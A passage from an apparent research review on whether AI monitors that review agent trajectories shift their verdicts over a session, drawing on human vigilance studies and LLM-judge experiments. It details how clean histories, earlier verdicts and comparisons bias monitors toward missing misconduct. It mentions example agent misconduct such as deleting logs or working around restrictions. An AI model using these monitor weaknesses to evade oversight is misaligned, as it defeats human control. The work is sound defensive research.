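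So a statement about past performance can shift a person's criterion without giving them new information about the images. A monitor that reads its earlier verdicts, or a note about how many cases it has missed, is in a somewhat similar position.

### Learning how many targets to expect

The idea that inspectors adjust to the rate of targets is older than most of this evidence. In 1955 James Deese described the observer as performing "a kind of averaging of previous input" and using the result to predict what would come next. In 1959 C. H. Baker developed this into an expectancy theory of vigilance, in which people estimate the typical interval between signals from the signals they have noticed. They expect little just after a signal, but their readiness rises toward the end of the typical interval, when they are most likely to detect another. A missed signal makes the interval seem longer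 than it is, so they expect fewer signals and miss more of them.

*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect signals faster and more accurately when the intervals between them are regular, as Baker's theory predicts. But people are right to think that a regular signal is due, just as a reviewer can be right to think that a bad trajectory is due in a batch known to contain exactly one. Baker's theory explains errors only if people have the same expectation when signals arrive at random.

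A. Craig proposed a different adjustment in the 1970s, called probability matching. People start a watch expecting more targets than there are, so they report too many. As they learn the real rate, they make fewer reports until the number matches the number of targets. This lowers their hit rate without any loss of alertness. Klein and Feltmate report that Craig reanalysed 30 published studies and found that probability matching accounted for much of the decrement.

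In the running example, matching would make the monitor miss more than half of the misconduct. To bring its 11.5 flags down to 2, the number of bad trajectories, the monitor would have to raise its criterion from 0.40 to about 1.31. Its hit rate would then fall from 80% to 47%, and its false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5%. About half of its flags would be correct, which would look like a great improvement to the people who read them. But if a miss is really 36 times as bad as a false alarm, the harm from the extra misses would outweigh the benefit of fewer false alarms.

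People can also keep expecting the signal rate they learned earlier after the rate has changed. In several of the studies in *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people trained with either frequent or rare signals and then took a test. Those who had trained with frequent signals did better, whatever the rate during the test. So an inspector's criterion may reflect an earlier job as much as the current one.

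### Professionals who lean against a streak

Inspectors who match their decisions to the rate of problems they have learned to expect become stricter as clean cases accumulate. Expecting a quota has the opposite effect, and the main evidence for this comes from people whose decisions affect others.

Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy*, studied three such groups. The first was US asylum judges, for whom they examined about 150,000 decisions. Courts assign cases to judges at random, and each judge takes them in the order they arrive, so one applicant's merits should have little to do with the next one's. Yet judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to reject an applicant if they had approved the previous one. The researchers estimate that case order alone reversed about 2% of decisions.

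Their second group was loan officers in India, who reviewed real past applications in an experiment. When their pay depended little on accuracy, the officers were up to 8 percentage points more likely to reject an application after approving the previous one. The third group was baseball umpires, who must call a pitch a strike if it passes through a defined zone. Cameras record where each pitch went, so the researchers could check whether these calls were correct. Over about 1.5 million calls, umpires were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike if the previous call had been a strike, and the effect was more than twice as large for pitches near the edge of the zone.

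People in all three groups tended to avoid repeating their last verdict, especially after longer streaks and when consecutive cases were similar or close together in time. Chen and colleagues think the gambler's fallacy fits this best: people expect short sequences to look balanced, so a third approval in a row seems suspicious. They found less support for the explanations that people were following explicit quotas or wanted to treat both sides fairly. But they couldn't rule out a contrast effect, in which a strong applicant makes the next one look weaker. In a monitor, a contrast effect would depend on what the earlier trajectories contained, while the gambler's fallacy would depend only on the earlier verdicts.

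Simonsohn and Gino (2013), in *Daily Horizons*, found a pattern closer to a quota in more than 9,000 interviews with MBA applicants. Interviewers saw a handful of applicants a day and scored each from 1 to 5. When the earlier applicants' average that day was 0.75 points higher, the next applicant's score was about 0.075 points lower. An applicant would have needed about 30 more points on the GMAT, the standard admissions test, to make up the difference. The researchers suggest that interviewers know roughly how scores should be spread overall and expect each day's scores to match, although a few applicants are far too small a sample to do so reliably. Interviewers could also produce much the same pattern by comparing each applicant with the earlier ones.

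A monitor's session has arbitrary boundaries, like an interviewer's day, so a monitor could make the same mistake and expect every 100 trajectories to include a bad one. But none of these professionals judged cases where one verdict was as rare as 1%. Approvals and rejections were both common, as were balls and strikes, so four identical verdicts in a row were already a streak. These studies therefore can't show how many clean cases in a row it would take, when only 1% are bad, for people to feel that a bad one was due.

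### When threats become rare

In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, Levari and colleagues (2018) came closer to a monitor's situation by making one category rare and giving no feedback. People saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from very purple to very blue, and judged whether each was blue. For one group, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6% during the experiment, and these people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Similarly, when threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral ones as threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, they began to reject harmless ones as unethical. Warning people about the effect didn't prevent it, and neither did instructing and paying them to be consistent.

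Here the criterion moved in the opposite direction from the low-prevalence effect, with people becoming readier to report the rare category. Feedback again seems to decide the direction. In experiments by Lyu and colleagues (2021), people widened the rare category when they got no feedback and narrowed it when they did. But Wolfe found only weak widening with images of skin lesions, and according to Caruso and colleagues, removing feedback in visual search tasks removes the strict bias without reliably producing a loose one.

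One explanation is that people judge each case partly by comparing it with other recent cases. Levari (2022) made this argument in *Range-frequency effects can explain and eliminate prevalence-induced concept change*, using an older theory of judgement. In that theory, a judgement is a weighted average of the case's position between the lowest and highest cases seen and the share of recent cases it exceeds.

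A trajectory that deserves a suspicion score of 4 on a scale from 1 to 10 lies a third of the way up the range. In a session where half of the trajectories are bad, it might be more suspicious than 50% of the others. If its position in the range and its rank count equally, its judged position is (33 + 50)/2, or about 42% of the way up. In a session that is nearly all clean, the same trajectory might be more suspicious than 95% of the others, which raises its judged position to 64%. This rise can occur without any expectation that a bad trajectory is due.

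This would affect borderline trajectories most, such as one in which an agent works around a restriction to finish a legitimate task. A very blue dot looks blue whatever other dots people have seen. But there is no sharp line between purple and blue, so the error in Levari's experiments was that people judged the same dot differently at different times. Much borderline conduct by agents also has no sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable, so the error there would also be inconsistency.

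### What a language model could share with human inspectors

An AI monitor has no counterpart to tiredness, boredom, or the kind of mind wandering that Dewis and colleagues measured. It presses no keys, so it can't form a motor habit, although a long column of identical verdicts in its context might make it more likely to repeat that verdict. These differences could remove a large part of the human effect, or most of it if mind wandering causes most of the misses, so the jump from 7% to 30% is not a reliable forecast for AI monitors.

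It is harder to tell how early quitting applies to AI monitors. A language model processes the whole record before it answers, but it chooses which steps to discuss in its written reasoning. A monitor that opens files or searches logs also chooses when to stop, so it could develop a habit of checking less after many clean trajectories.

The effects of expectation and comparison seem the most likely to carry over from people to AI monitors, because they depend only on information, and a session provides plenty of it. A monitor has every earlier case and its own verdicts in view, while a person remembers only the last few cases well, so comparison with earlier cases could affect the monitor more than it affects people. The monitor could also have learned the gambler's fallacy from human writing, or an expectation from its training about how common problems are, much as people carry over the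 signal rate they trained with.

The human evidence still doesn't support a single prediction about the direction of drift. Without feedback, which a monitor also lacks, people became somewhat less willing to report a target in some search tasks, didn't change in others, and became more willing to flag ambiguous items in classification tasks. Reviewing a trajectory involves both search and classification, because the monitor has to find the one bad step in dozens of pages and decide whether a questionable step counts as misconduct. If it followed the human pattern in both, it would miss more of the well-hidden cases and flag more of the borderline clean ones as the session went on. Anyone who calculated d′ from the lower hit rate and higher false-alarm rate would record a loss of sensitivity, even though the change came from two criterion shifts in opposite directions.

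## Do language-model judges follow the verdicts they have already given?

Language-model judges change some of their verdicts when earlier verdicts are in view, mostly on cases they were already unsure about. It is less clear whether they move towards the earlier verdicts. The main experiment reports the direction of the change inconsistently, and a newer one found that some models follow past decisions while others don't.

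In all of these experiments, a language model grades short items such as code snippets, comments or refund requests, and good and bad items are both common. A monitor reads dozens of pages per trajectory and finds almost every trajectory clean.

### Verdicts with and without a history

chutapp's public repository *AMEL* contains the code and data for the experiment closest to a monitor's session. Its name refers to "accumulated message effects" on language models' judgements. The judges answered one of three questions: whether a piece of code was ready for production, whether a comment was appropriate, or whether a meal was a healthy choice. "Yes" always meant that the item was acceptable. Each question had 21 test items, about a third clearly good, a third clearly bad and a third ambiguous.

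The judges saw each item both alone and at the end of a conversation containing 5, 10, 20 or 50 other items with verdicts. These earlier verdicts were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. The researcher had written the histories in advance, with correct verdicts, so the judges had not reached those verdicts themselves. With ten repetitions of each combination, the experiment took 84,088 calls to 12 models.

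In 15.3% of the combinations, the majority answer with a history differed from the majority answer without one. The share was 29% for code, 11% for comments and 6% for meals. Some of these changes are due to chance, because a judge that is split on an item can easily give different majorities in two sets of ten answers. But judges were close to evenly split in only about 6% of cases, so chance can't explain most of the changes.

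Ten of the 12 models shifted significantly. Within the Anthropic and OpenAI families, the larger models shifted less, but Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic's monitors used in April 2026, still shifted. The estimate for Opus is less certain than most because 22% of its answers were too hedged to count as "yes" or "no".

Judges' answers shifted about twice as much on the items they were least sure of as on items where they had given the same answer all ten times (0.36 against 0.15 standard deviations). The judges' own uncertainty predicted these shifts better than the researcher's labels did. On 79% of the items labelled ambiguous, the judges had given the same answer every time when they saw the item alone.

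Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, found a similar pattern with a different kind of context. They gave 13 safety judges explanations of slang, events or local terms that appeared in the prompts under review. On one set of prompts, the judges kept more than 70% of their verdicts, and they changed them more often when a prompt contained words that are rare in training data. If monitors respond the same way, the earlier context in a session would probably not change their verdict on an agent that plainly deletes its logs, but it could change their verdicts on borderline conduct and on unfamiliar tools or codebases.

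### Which way did the verdicts move?

The reported scores suggest that most histories make judges less likely to say "no", although the researcher concludes the opposite. This reading assumes that the definition of the score is right. The score is the change in the probability of the history's majority answer, which is "yes" for yes-heavy histories and "no" for no-heavy or evenly split ones. A negative score after a no-heavy history should therefore mean that judges said "no" less often.

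The written conclusion makes sense only if the score is really the change in the probability of "yes". The table compares the two readings.

| Earlier verdicts | Average score | Reading 1: change in the majority answer | Reading 2: change in "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% "no" | −0.113 | "yes" up 11 points | "yes" down 11 points |
| Evenly split | −0.101 | "yes" up 10 points | "yes" down 10 points |
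| 90% "yes" | +0.053 | "yes" up 5 points | "yes" up 5 points |

In the first reading, any history of verdicts makes judges more likely to accept, and a history of mostly "no" verdicts has the largest effect. In the second, judges follow the majority verdict when the history is skewed and become more likely to reject when it is evenly split.

The first reading is much more likely to be right. In a follow-up on code review, the researcher recorded the probability that two small models would begin their answer with "yes". Without a history, it was 0.13 for GPT-4.1 Nano and 0.14 for Llama 3.2 3B, and it rose both after histories of mostly "no" verdicts and after histories of mostly "yes" verdicts. The appendix also lists five rude or inflammatory comments that GPT-4.1 Nano rejected ten times out of ten when it saw them alone. After ten mostly negative verdicts, it accepted each one ten times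 out of ten. Each comment has a score of −1.

In another follow-up, the same two models reviewed code after histories of verdicts skewed towards "no", and their average scores were between −0.36 and −0.39. The probability of "yes" started at about 0.13, so a fall of that size must have been in the probability of "no", which means that "yes" became more common for these two models.

For the other ten models, the main evidence is how the score is defined, but the researcher describes negative scores as conforming to the history in one place and as resisting it in another. An earlier summary by chutapp reported "assimilation, not contrast", while the later analysis concludes that judges conform when the skew matches an item's correct answer and resist when it doesn't. The repository's main data file lists every answer next to the kind of history that came before it, so counting the "yes" answers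 in each condition would show whether the judges conformed or resisted.

The two readings agree about the condition most like a monitor's session, in which 90% of the earlier verdicts were "acceptable". Judges in that condition became about 5 points more likely to call the next item acceptable. If a monitor became that much more likely to accept bad trajectories, its hit rate in the running example would fall from 80% to 75%. This is equivalent to raising the criterion by about 0.17, a third of the 0.5 shift considered earlier. The researcher's statistical model implies that a yes-heavy history raised the acceptance of ambiguous items by about 4 points and of clearly bad items by less than half a point.

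The readings imply different results for a session that is 99% clean. If judges follow the majority, a 99% history might influence them more than a 90% one, the most skewed in the experiment. If any history of verdicts makes judges more accepting, the long run of clean verdicts isn't what causes the shift. The yes-heavy histories had the smallest effect in the first reading, which looks more like slight compensation than assimilation.

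The wording of the monitor's question might matter too. In this experiment "yes" meant "acceptable", but a monitor asked whether a trajectory contains misconduct answers "yes" or "true" to flag it. If a history makes a model more likely to say "yes", rather than more likely to accept, such a monitor would flag more trajectories. The researcher tried to separate these explanations by asking two models whether code should be rejected, but 21 items were too few to tell.

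### Correct verdicts as helpful examples

The shift towards "yes" may not be a bias. Every verdict in the histories was correct, so the histories also showed the judges what counts as production-ready code. The two small models were too strict when they saw the code alone. They gave "yes" an average probability of 0.13 or 0.14, although about a third of the code was clearly good. A judge this strict would become more accurate by saying "yes" more often.

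The results by type of item fit this explanation. After histories of mostly "no" verdicts, judges moved towards "yes" on items whose correct answer was "yes", and their judgments of clearly bad items hardly changed under any history. Conversations about ordinary factual questions had a much smaller effect, so the earlier verdicts seem to matter more than the presence of earlier text.

But a judge that had only become more lenient could produce the same results. Leniency would first change verdicts on uncertain items, and the judges were almost never uncertain about the clearly bad ones. The ambiguous items can't settle the question, because the researcher coded "yes" as the correct answer to all of them for convenience. The experiment therefore can't show whether the judges' sensitivity improved or only their criterion changed.

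A monitor would also learn from worse examples, because nobody corrects its verdicts during a session. In the running example, nearly all of the monitor's "clean" verdicts are right, but about six in seven of its flags are wrong. If it treated these verdicts as examples, it would learn a lot about what clean trajectories look like, but most of its examples of misconduct would be false alarms.

### Five turns or fifty

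Judges shifted about as much after 5 earlier verdicts as after 50. The experiment had no shorter histories, so the shift may be complete even sooner. Llama 3.2 3B was a partial exception. Between 5 and 50 turns, its probability of "yes" rose by a further 0.04 after no-heavy histories and 0.13 after yes-heavy ones. The yes-heavy histories resemble a monitor's session, but this result comes from one small model.

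If monitors behave like most of these judges, "drift" is slightly misleading, because most of the change would happen in the first few trajectories and the monitor would then stop changing. Comparing its verdicts on trajectories 50 and 150 would show no change, even if both differed from the verdicts it would have given in a fresh context.

A Bayesian estimate of prevalence would behave differently, since 50 clean trajectories are stronger evidence than 5. A judge with the short effective memory that Gupta and colleagues found in small models would level off quickly, but it should react more to recent verdicts than to old ones. The researcher tested this with 50-turn histories in which five verdicts skewed towards "no" came at the start, came at the end, or were spread throughout. The verdicts in the other 45 turns were evenly split. The average scores were −0.36, −0.39 and −0.38 respectively,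 so the position of the skewed verdicts did not seem to matter.

The 45 even turns in that test could have caused the whole shift, because evenly split histories of 50 turns with no skewed block produced scores of −0.30 and −0.45 for the same two models, an average of about −0.38. The test therefore doesn't show that a few skewed verdicts are enough to move a judge, or that an old flag influences a monitor as much as a recent one.

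### When most of the examples say "accept"

A related effect is majority-label bias. In 2021 Zhao and colleagues showed that GPT-3 leaned towards whichever label was most common among the few labelled examples in its prompt. A long run of "clean" verdicts in a monitor's context resembles a set of examples that nearly all have the same label.

*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) tested whether the bias affects judges. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, judged whether answers to questions about videos matched the reference answers. Its prompt included one of four sets of four examples with verdicts. One set had three acceptances and one rejection, another had the reverse, and two were balanced. The judge reviewed the same answers with each set, and the researchers compared its verdicts with those of two human annotators, using another model to settle disagreements.

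When most of the examples were acceptances, the judge accepted 86.0% of the answers in one dataset and 83.0% in the other, compared with human consensus rates of 56.5% and 63.5%. Mostly rejecting examples did not cause a similar drop, as the judge accepted 58.0% and 64.0%, about as many as with balanced examples.

Treating each rejection as a flag puts these results in the same terms as a monitor's. In the first dataset, the judge had a hit rate of 54% to 62% and a false-alarm rate of 32% to 37% with balanced examples. With mostly accepting examples, the hit rate fell to 24% and the false-alarm rate to 6%. Sensitivity did not fall (d′ was 0.84, compared with 0.43 and 0.78 for the balanced sets), but the criterion rose from about 0.1 to 1.1. In the second dataset, the criterion rose by about 0.6.

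Assimilation in a monitor would look like a rise in its criterion. In the running example, a rise of 0.6 to 1.0 would reduce the hit rate from 80% to between 44% and 60%, and would also reduce false alarms.

Still, the result comes from a single set of accepting examples, which also had a different mix of question types. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the mix can't explain such a large jump, partly because prompts with a single accepting example also produced more acceptances than prompts with a single rejecting one. But those differences were only 5 and 7 points, and acceptance rates varied by up to 18 points between sets of examples. The experiment also tested skews only up to 3 to 1, far weaker than 99 to 1.

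They suggest that the effect runs in one direction because the judge already tends to accept answers, so examples of acceptance reinforce that tendency, while examples of rejection first have to overcome it. But with balanced examples, the judge showed little sign of that tendency, accepting slightly fewer answers than the human consensus in three of four comparisons. If the explanation is still right, a monitor that strongly expects agents to be honest would be especially vulnerable to a long clean history.

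### Past decisions on similar cases

A history usually varies both the past verdicts and the facts of the cases. In the accumulated-message experiment, a history with many rejections also contained a lot of bad code. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, varied the decisions and the facts separately, using refund, warranty and claim requests under written policies. They chose 65 requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied, and showed each one next to three nearly identical past cases.

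One request came from an Airbnb guest whose hot water ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek approved it in three of six attempts when it saw no past cases. The researchers then added three past cases that the policy didn't cover, such as a shower head that sprayed slightly to one side. DeepSeek approved the request in none of six attempts when those cases were labeled "deny", and in all six when they were labeled "approve".

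Across all 65 requests, changing the labels on past cases from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39.1 percentage points. The same change raised the approval rates of Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna by 11 to 28 points. Yao and colleagues detected no such effect in Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra or GPT-6.1 Sol, and with a second set of past cases, Sol's approval rate fell by about 8 points. Approval rates for individual requests can change even when the average effect is near zero. With that second set, "approve" labels made Opus more likely to approve 11 of the requests and less likely to approve 20.

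Denials influenced DeepSeek more than approvals did. Labeling cases "deny" lowered its approval rate by 26 to 28 points compared with showing the same cases without any decision, while labeling them "approve" raised it by 5 to 18 points. Ahmad and colleagues found the opposite asymmetry, so a monitor's designer can't assume that only lenient verdicts influence later ones. One early flag might make the monitor more suspicious of similar trajectories, even in an otherwise clean session.

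The effect of the labels on DeepSeek depended heavily on how similar the past cases were to the current request. When the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the effect fell from 39.6 points to 6.3, which was too small to detect reliably. Since most trajectories in a session are unrelated, their verdicts might have little influence on one another. But agents also attempt the same task many times, so a monitor could see several near-copies in a row, and a wrong verdict on the first could spread to the rest. DeepSeek was also tested on requests that people had judged. Compared with its verdicts without past cases, it agreed with people 20.5 points more often when the labels matched the human answer and 18.6 points less often when the labels contradicted it.

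Changing the prompt reduced the label effect but didn't eliminate it. Warning the model that some past decisions might be wrong reduced the effect from 39.0 to 21.8 points, and telling it not to rely on them reduced it to 29.1. In a separate test with fictional policies, the effect was 37.5 points when DeepSeek reasoned before answering and 55.1 when it didn't.

The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. In all six Claude and GPT models, unlabelled cases that deserved approval led to fewer approvals of the current request than cases that deserved denial. The same contrast could explain why histories of mostly "no" answers made judges say "yes" in the accumulated-message experiment, because mediocre code looks better after a lot of bad code. After 99 clean trajectories, a monitor could therefore be influenced in two opposing ways. Its earlier verdicts would suggest that the next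 trajectory is clean, while the good conduct in those trajectories would make a small violation stand out. If the largest models respond mainly to this contrast in conduct, they may flag too much.

The most similar past case is an earlier verdict on the same item. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such verdicts on judges that scored texts from 0 to 5. Some prompts described the text as a revision and gave a low earlier score, which the researchers had picked at random. Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores with this information than without it. In GPT-4.1, the model the researchers examined most closely, the presence of an earlier score mattered much more than its exact value. The average effect was smallest for code review, at 0.05 points, compared with about 0.3 for the other kinds of text.

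That would matter for a monitor that judges one long trajectory in several passes. If each pass includes the score from the previous one, one inaccurate early score could raise or lower all the later ones, and agreement among the scores would be much weaker evidence than it appears.

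## Do language-model judges compensate after a run of one verdict?

In the most detailed experiment on this question, three language-model judges did compensate. They were less likely to accept a research proposal right after accepting one than right after rejecting one. But only the last one to three verdicts had this effect, so the result gives little reason to expect a monitor to become steadily more likely to flag over a hundred clean trajectories. The experiment also found that the same judge can be harsh throughout one session and lenient throughout the next, which may matter more for a monitor.

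### Thirty proposals in two hundred orders

Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, gave the same 30 research proposals to Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, all small by current standards. Each of 200 batches put all 30 proposals into one context in a new random order, and the judge accepted or rejected them one after another. All three judges saw the same 200 orders, and each gave 6,000 verdicts. Accepting a proposal corresponds to a monitor's "clean" verdict and rejecting one corresponds to a flag, so a harsh judge resembles a monitor that flags readily.

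Gemini accepted 73.0% of the proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came right after an acceptance, a gap of 6.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 8.9). Asylum judges and baseball umpires show gaps in the same direction.

A small gap would appear even if the judge ignored its earlier verdicts, because each batch contains every proposal exactly once. Suppose a judge always accepts the same 20 of the 30 proposals. After an acceptance, it would accept 19 of the other 29 (65.5%), compared with 20 of the other 29 (69.0%) after a rejection. The difference is 1/29, or about 3.4 points, and it would be smaller if the judge's verdict on a given proposal sometimes varied. This effect can therefore explain at most about half of Gemini's gap, and the low end of that gap's confidence interval is above 3.4 points.

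### The model, term by term

Li and Ding fitted a statistical model to each judge's verdicts. It has four terms:

log-odds of acceptance = quality of the proposal + effect of earlier verdicts + first-position effect + batch shift

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), so 50% corresponds to 0 and 70% to about 0.85. Adding a fixed amount to the log-odds changes a probability near 50% much more than one near 0% or 100%.

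The first term is a separate number for each proposal that represents how good the judge considers it. With this term in the model, a strong proposal that happens to follow a weak one doesn't count as evidence of compensation, and neither does the small gap that comes from drawing without replacement.

The second term adds a fixed amount for each recent verdict that was an acceptance. Li and Ding used standard model-selection criteria to choose how many verdicts to include for each judge, which was one for Gemini and three for GPT-5.4-mini and Claude. In all three judges, an acceptance made another acceptance less likely. For Gemini the amount is −0.529, so a proposal with a 70% chance of being accepted after a rejection has a 58% chance after an acceptance. Claude reacted more strongly, with −1.055 for the last verdict, −0.380 for the one before and −0.311 for the third-last. With Claude,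 a proposal with a 70% chance after three rejections would have a 45% chance if the last verdict were an acceptance instead, and a 29% chance if all three were. For GPT-5.4-mini, only the last and third-last verdicts had clear effects.

The third term applies only to the first proposal in a batch, which has no earlier verdicts, and it differs greatly between the judges. Claude was very lenient at the start (+1.879), so the proposal in the last example would have a 94% chance of acceptance in first position. Gemini's first-position effect is −0.528, almost exactly the same as the effect of a previous acceptance, so it was about as strict with the first proposal as with one that followed an acceptance.

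The last term is a random number that the model draws once per batch and adds to all 30 proposals. It represents how lenient or harsh the judge is across that batch.

To check the model, Li and Ding collected 100 new batches of the same proposals and simulated them 500 times with the model, without refitting it. They compared how often each combination of two verdicts (such as a rejection and then an acceptance) occurred one, two and three positions apart in the real and simulated batches, which gave 12 comparisons per judge. Of the 36 observed values, 34 fell within the simulations' 95% ranges, which were only 1.3 to 5.5 percentage points wide. Both misses involved GPT-5.4-mini, which accepted a proposal two or three positions after a rejection slightly more often than predicted. The model fitted to Gemini uses only one past verdict, but it also predicted the combinations two and three positions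 apart.

This is good evidence that the model describes these judges on these proposals. Li and Ding warn that other judges and tasks may need a different version of the model. The check compares verdicts at most three positions apart, so it could miss pressure that builds slowly over 20 or 30 verdicts.

### Harsh sessions and lenient sessions

The batch shifts were large. The table shows how a shift of one standard deviation in either direction affects a proposal that the judge would accept 70% of the time in an average batch.

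| Judge | Overall acceptance rate | Earlier verdicts in the model | Variance of the batch shift | Chance in a harsher batch | Chance in a more lenient batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.6% | 1 | 0.446 | 54% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.5% | 3 | 1.173 | 44% | 87% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.7% | 3 | 0.418 | 55% | 82% |

For Gemini, the standard deviation is √0.446 ≈ 0.67. Subtracting it from 0.85 gives log-odds of 0.18, or 54%, and adding it gives 1.52, or 82%. About a third of batches would shift by more than this, up or down.

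A monitor whose readiness to flag varied as much as Gemini's readiness to reject would be hard to rely on. In the running example, a shift of one standard deviation towards leniency would lower the hit rate from 80% to 67% and the false-alarm rate from 5% to 2.6%. An equal shift towards harshness would raise them to 89% and 9.3%. On average, the monitor would flag about 7 of the same 200 trajectories after the lenient shift and about 20 after the harsh one. Someone comparing two such sessions could easily mistake the difference for drift or for a real change in how the agents behave.

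Every batch contained the same proposals, so weaker material can't explain the harsh batches. The batches differed only in the order of the proposals and in random variation in the judge's output. Since all three judges saw the same orders, comparing the judges batch by batch would show whether some orders made every judge harsher.

The model assumes that a batch's shift is present from the first verdict, but the judge's early verdicts could also create it. If the first few verdicts set a standard that later ones follow, a batch that begins with several rejections would stay harsh, and the fitted shift would include most of this effect. A judge could then compensate for its last verdict while assimilating to the session as a whole. Batch shifts may also hide some of the compensation in the raw figures, because rejections follow rejections more often than usual in a harsh batch. This makes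 the gap between 73.0% and 66.6% smaller than it would be within a single batch.

A grading experiment came closer to a monitor's session because the judge received one item at a time, with its earlier grades in context. In *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Grok 4.1 Fast grade 50 students' reports on research papers. The model graded the reports in three arrangements: separately, in one continuing conversation in alphabetical order, and in another in reverse order. The researchers ran each arrangement three times and averaged the grades.

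Grades from both continuing conversations differed significantly from those given in separate grading. The two orders did not differ significantly in their overall grade level, but they ranked the reports differently. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency, agreement was 0.53 between the two orders, and 0.37 and 0.51 between each order and separate grading. When Grok graded a larger set of 180 reports separately several times, agreement between runs was 0.67 or better.

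Separate grading also seemed to identify weak reports more reliably. Its bottom fifth included 42% of the reports that human graders had marked low, compared with 33% and 25% for the two conversations. But the percentages suggest that there were only 12 such reports, in which case each result differs from the next by one report. Zhou and colleagues compared whole arrangements rather than isolating the effect of the preceding grade, so their experiment shows that a shared context changes verdicts but not whether Grok compensated for earlier ones.

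### Threshold priming, an earlier result

Researchers had already seen language models' judgments lean away from earlier items. Scholer and colleagues (2013) found that people judging how relevant documents are to a search query give higher scores after seeing poor documents, an effect called threshold priming. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models do the same.

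Each prompt contained a batch of documents to score from 0 to 3. The batch opened with four or eight documents, which human assessors had scored 0 in one version and 3 in the other. Then came four or eight documents that the assessors had scored 2. These later documents were the same in both versions, so any difference in their scores had to come from the opening ones. The researchers repeated this 20 times for each of ten search queries.

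GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the smaller Llama 2 model scored later documents lower after highly relevant documents than after irrelevant ones, at every batch length. In the longest batches, GPT-4's average score for the later documents was about 1.3 after eight highly relevant documents and 2.1 after eight irrelevant ones. The larger Llama 2 model showed the same effect in the shortest batches, no clear effect in longer ones, and a slight opposite effect in the longest. For one query, about Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation, GPT-4 also gave higher scores after highly relevant documents in two of the three arrangements.

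These models are long out of date, but a follow-up with somewhat newer ones suggests that the effect depends on the prompt. In *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) told GPT-3.5 and two Llama 3 models to judge as someone with a given personality would. Telling the models to be highly agreeable reduced the effect in all eight arrangements for both Llama models and in none for GPT-3.5. Telling them to be emotionally stable reduced it in six of the eight for every model. But the researchers measured only the size of the difference between the two versions, so a judge's scores could have become less accurate even as that difference shrank.

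### A quota, a habit of alternating, or a comparison?

A quota expectation would be the most worrying explanation for a monitor, because its effect would grow over a long clean run. But it fits Li and Ding's results poorly. A judge that expected to accept 20 of the 30 proposals would have to keep count of all its acceptances so far, and the pressure to reject would be strongest once it had reached 20. The fitted models include only the last one to three verdicts. A fixed quota would also make the number of acceptances similar in every batch, but the judges varied a lot from batch to batch. A different quota for each batch could explain that variation, but the judge would still have to keep count.

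A habit of alternating would explain the short memory better. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked versions of Llama 3.1 for sequences of ten random whole numbers from 0 to 10. A random sequence of this length most often contains three repeats. The sequences from the base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions or give answers that people prefer, also most often contained three. After such training, the most common number of repeats was zero. Models that have learned to avoid repetition could also avoid it when they list verdicts, although these models were asked for random numbers and a judge is not asked for random verdicts.

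The judge may also be comparing each proposal with the one before it. Li and Ding's model includes the current proposal's quality but not the previous one's. Since a rejected proposal is usually weak, an apparent reaction to the rejection may be a reaction to the weak proposal. Threshold priming has the same ambiguity, because the opening documents differed in quality and presumably also in the scores the judge gave them.

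Yao and colleagues showed past cases without any decisions. The six Claude and GPT models' approval rates were still 13 to 41 percentage points lower after good past cases than after bad ones. Because the models saw no verdicts, neither a quota nor a habit of alternating could have caused the difference.

Comparison also seems to depend less than imitation does on how similar the cases are. When the past cases were variants of a different request under the same policy, their decisions had almost no influence on DeepSeek, but the influence of their facts fell only from 30.3 points to 16.7. Most trajectories in a session differ from one another at least as much as these requests did. If monitors respond the same way, they will be more likely to compensate than to assimilate.

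Yao and colleagues suggest two ways the comparison could work. The model might notice what the current request lacks by seeing it in the other cases, or good cases might raise its standard in general. Their data fit both explanations, but the difference would matter for a monitor. After several agents have asked permission before deleting files, one that deletes them without asking is easier to notice, which could be useful if the missing step is really a violation. A generally higher standard would only add false alarms on borderline conduct.

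Comparison has the most direct support of these explanations, and it may well act together with a habit of alternating. A quota is the least likely explanation for these judges, but it could still influence a monitor whose instructions suggest one, for example by mentioning how many flags the human reviewers can read each day.

### Why ready-made histories may give different results

In Sid-Ali Temkit's accumulated-message experiment (chutapp's *AMEL* repository), a history of mostly "acceptable" verdicts made judges slightly more likely to accept the next item. This can be consistent with Li and Ding's apparently opposite result because the two experiments varied different things. Temkit changed the overall share of acceptances in the history. Li and Ding always used the same 30 proposals, so their experiment mainly measured reactions to the last few verdicts. A judge could become more lenient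 in a session full of good items and still be a little harsher right after each acceptance.

The source of the earlier verdicts may also matter. Temkit's histories contained only correct verdicts, which are worth following, but a judge that follows its own earlier verdicts may just repeat its mistakes.

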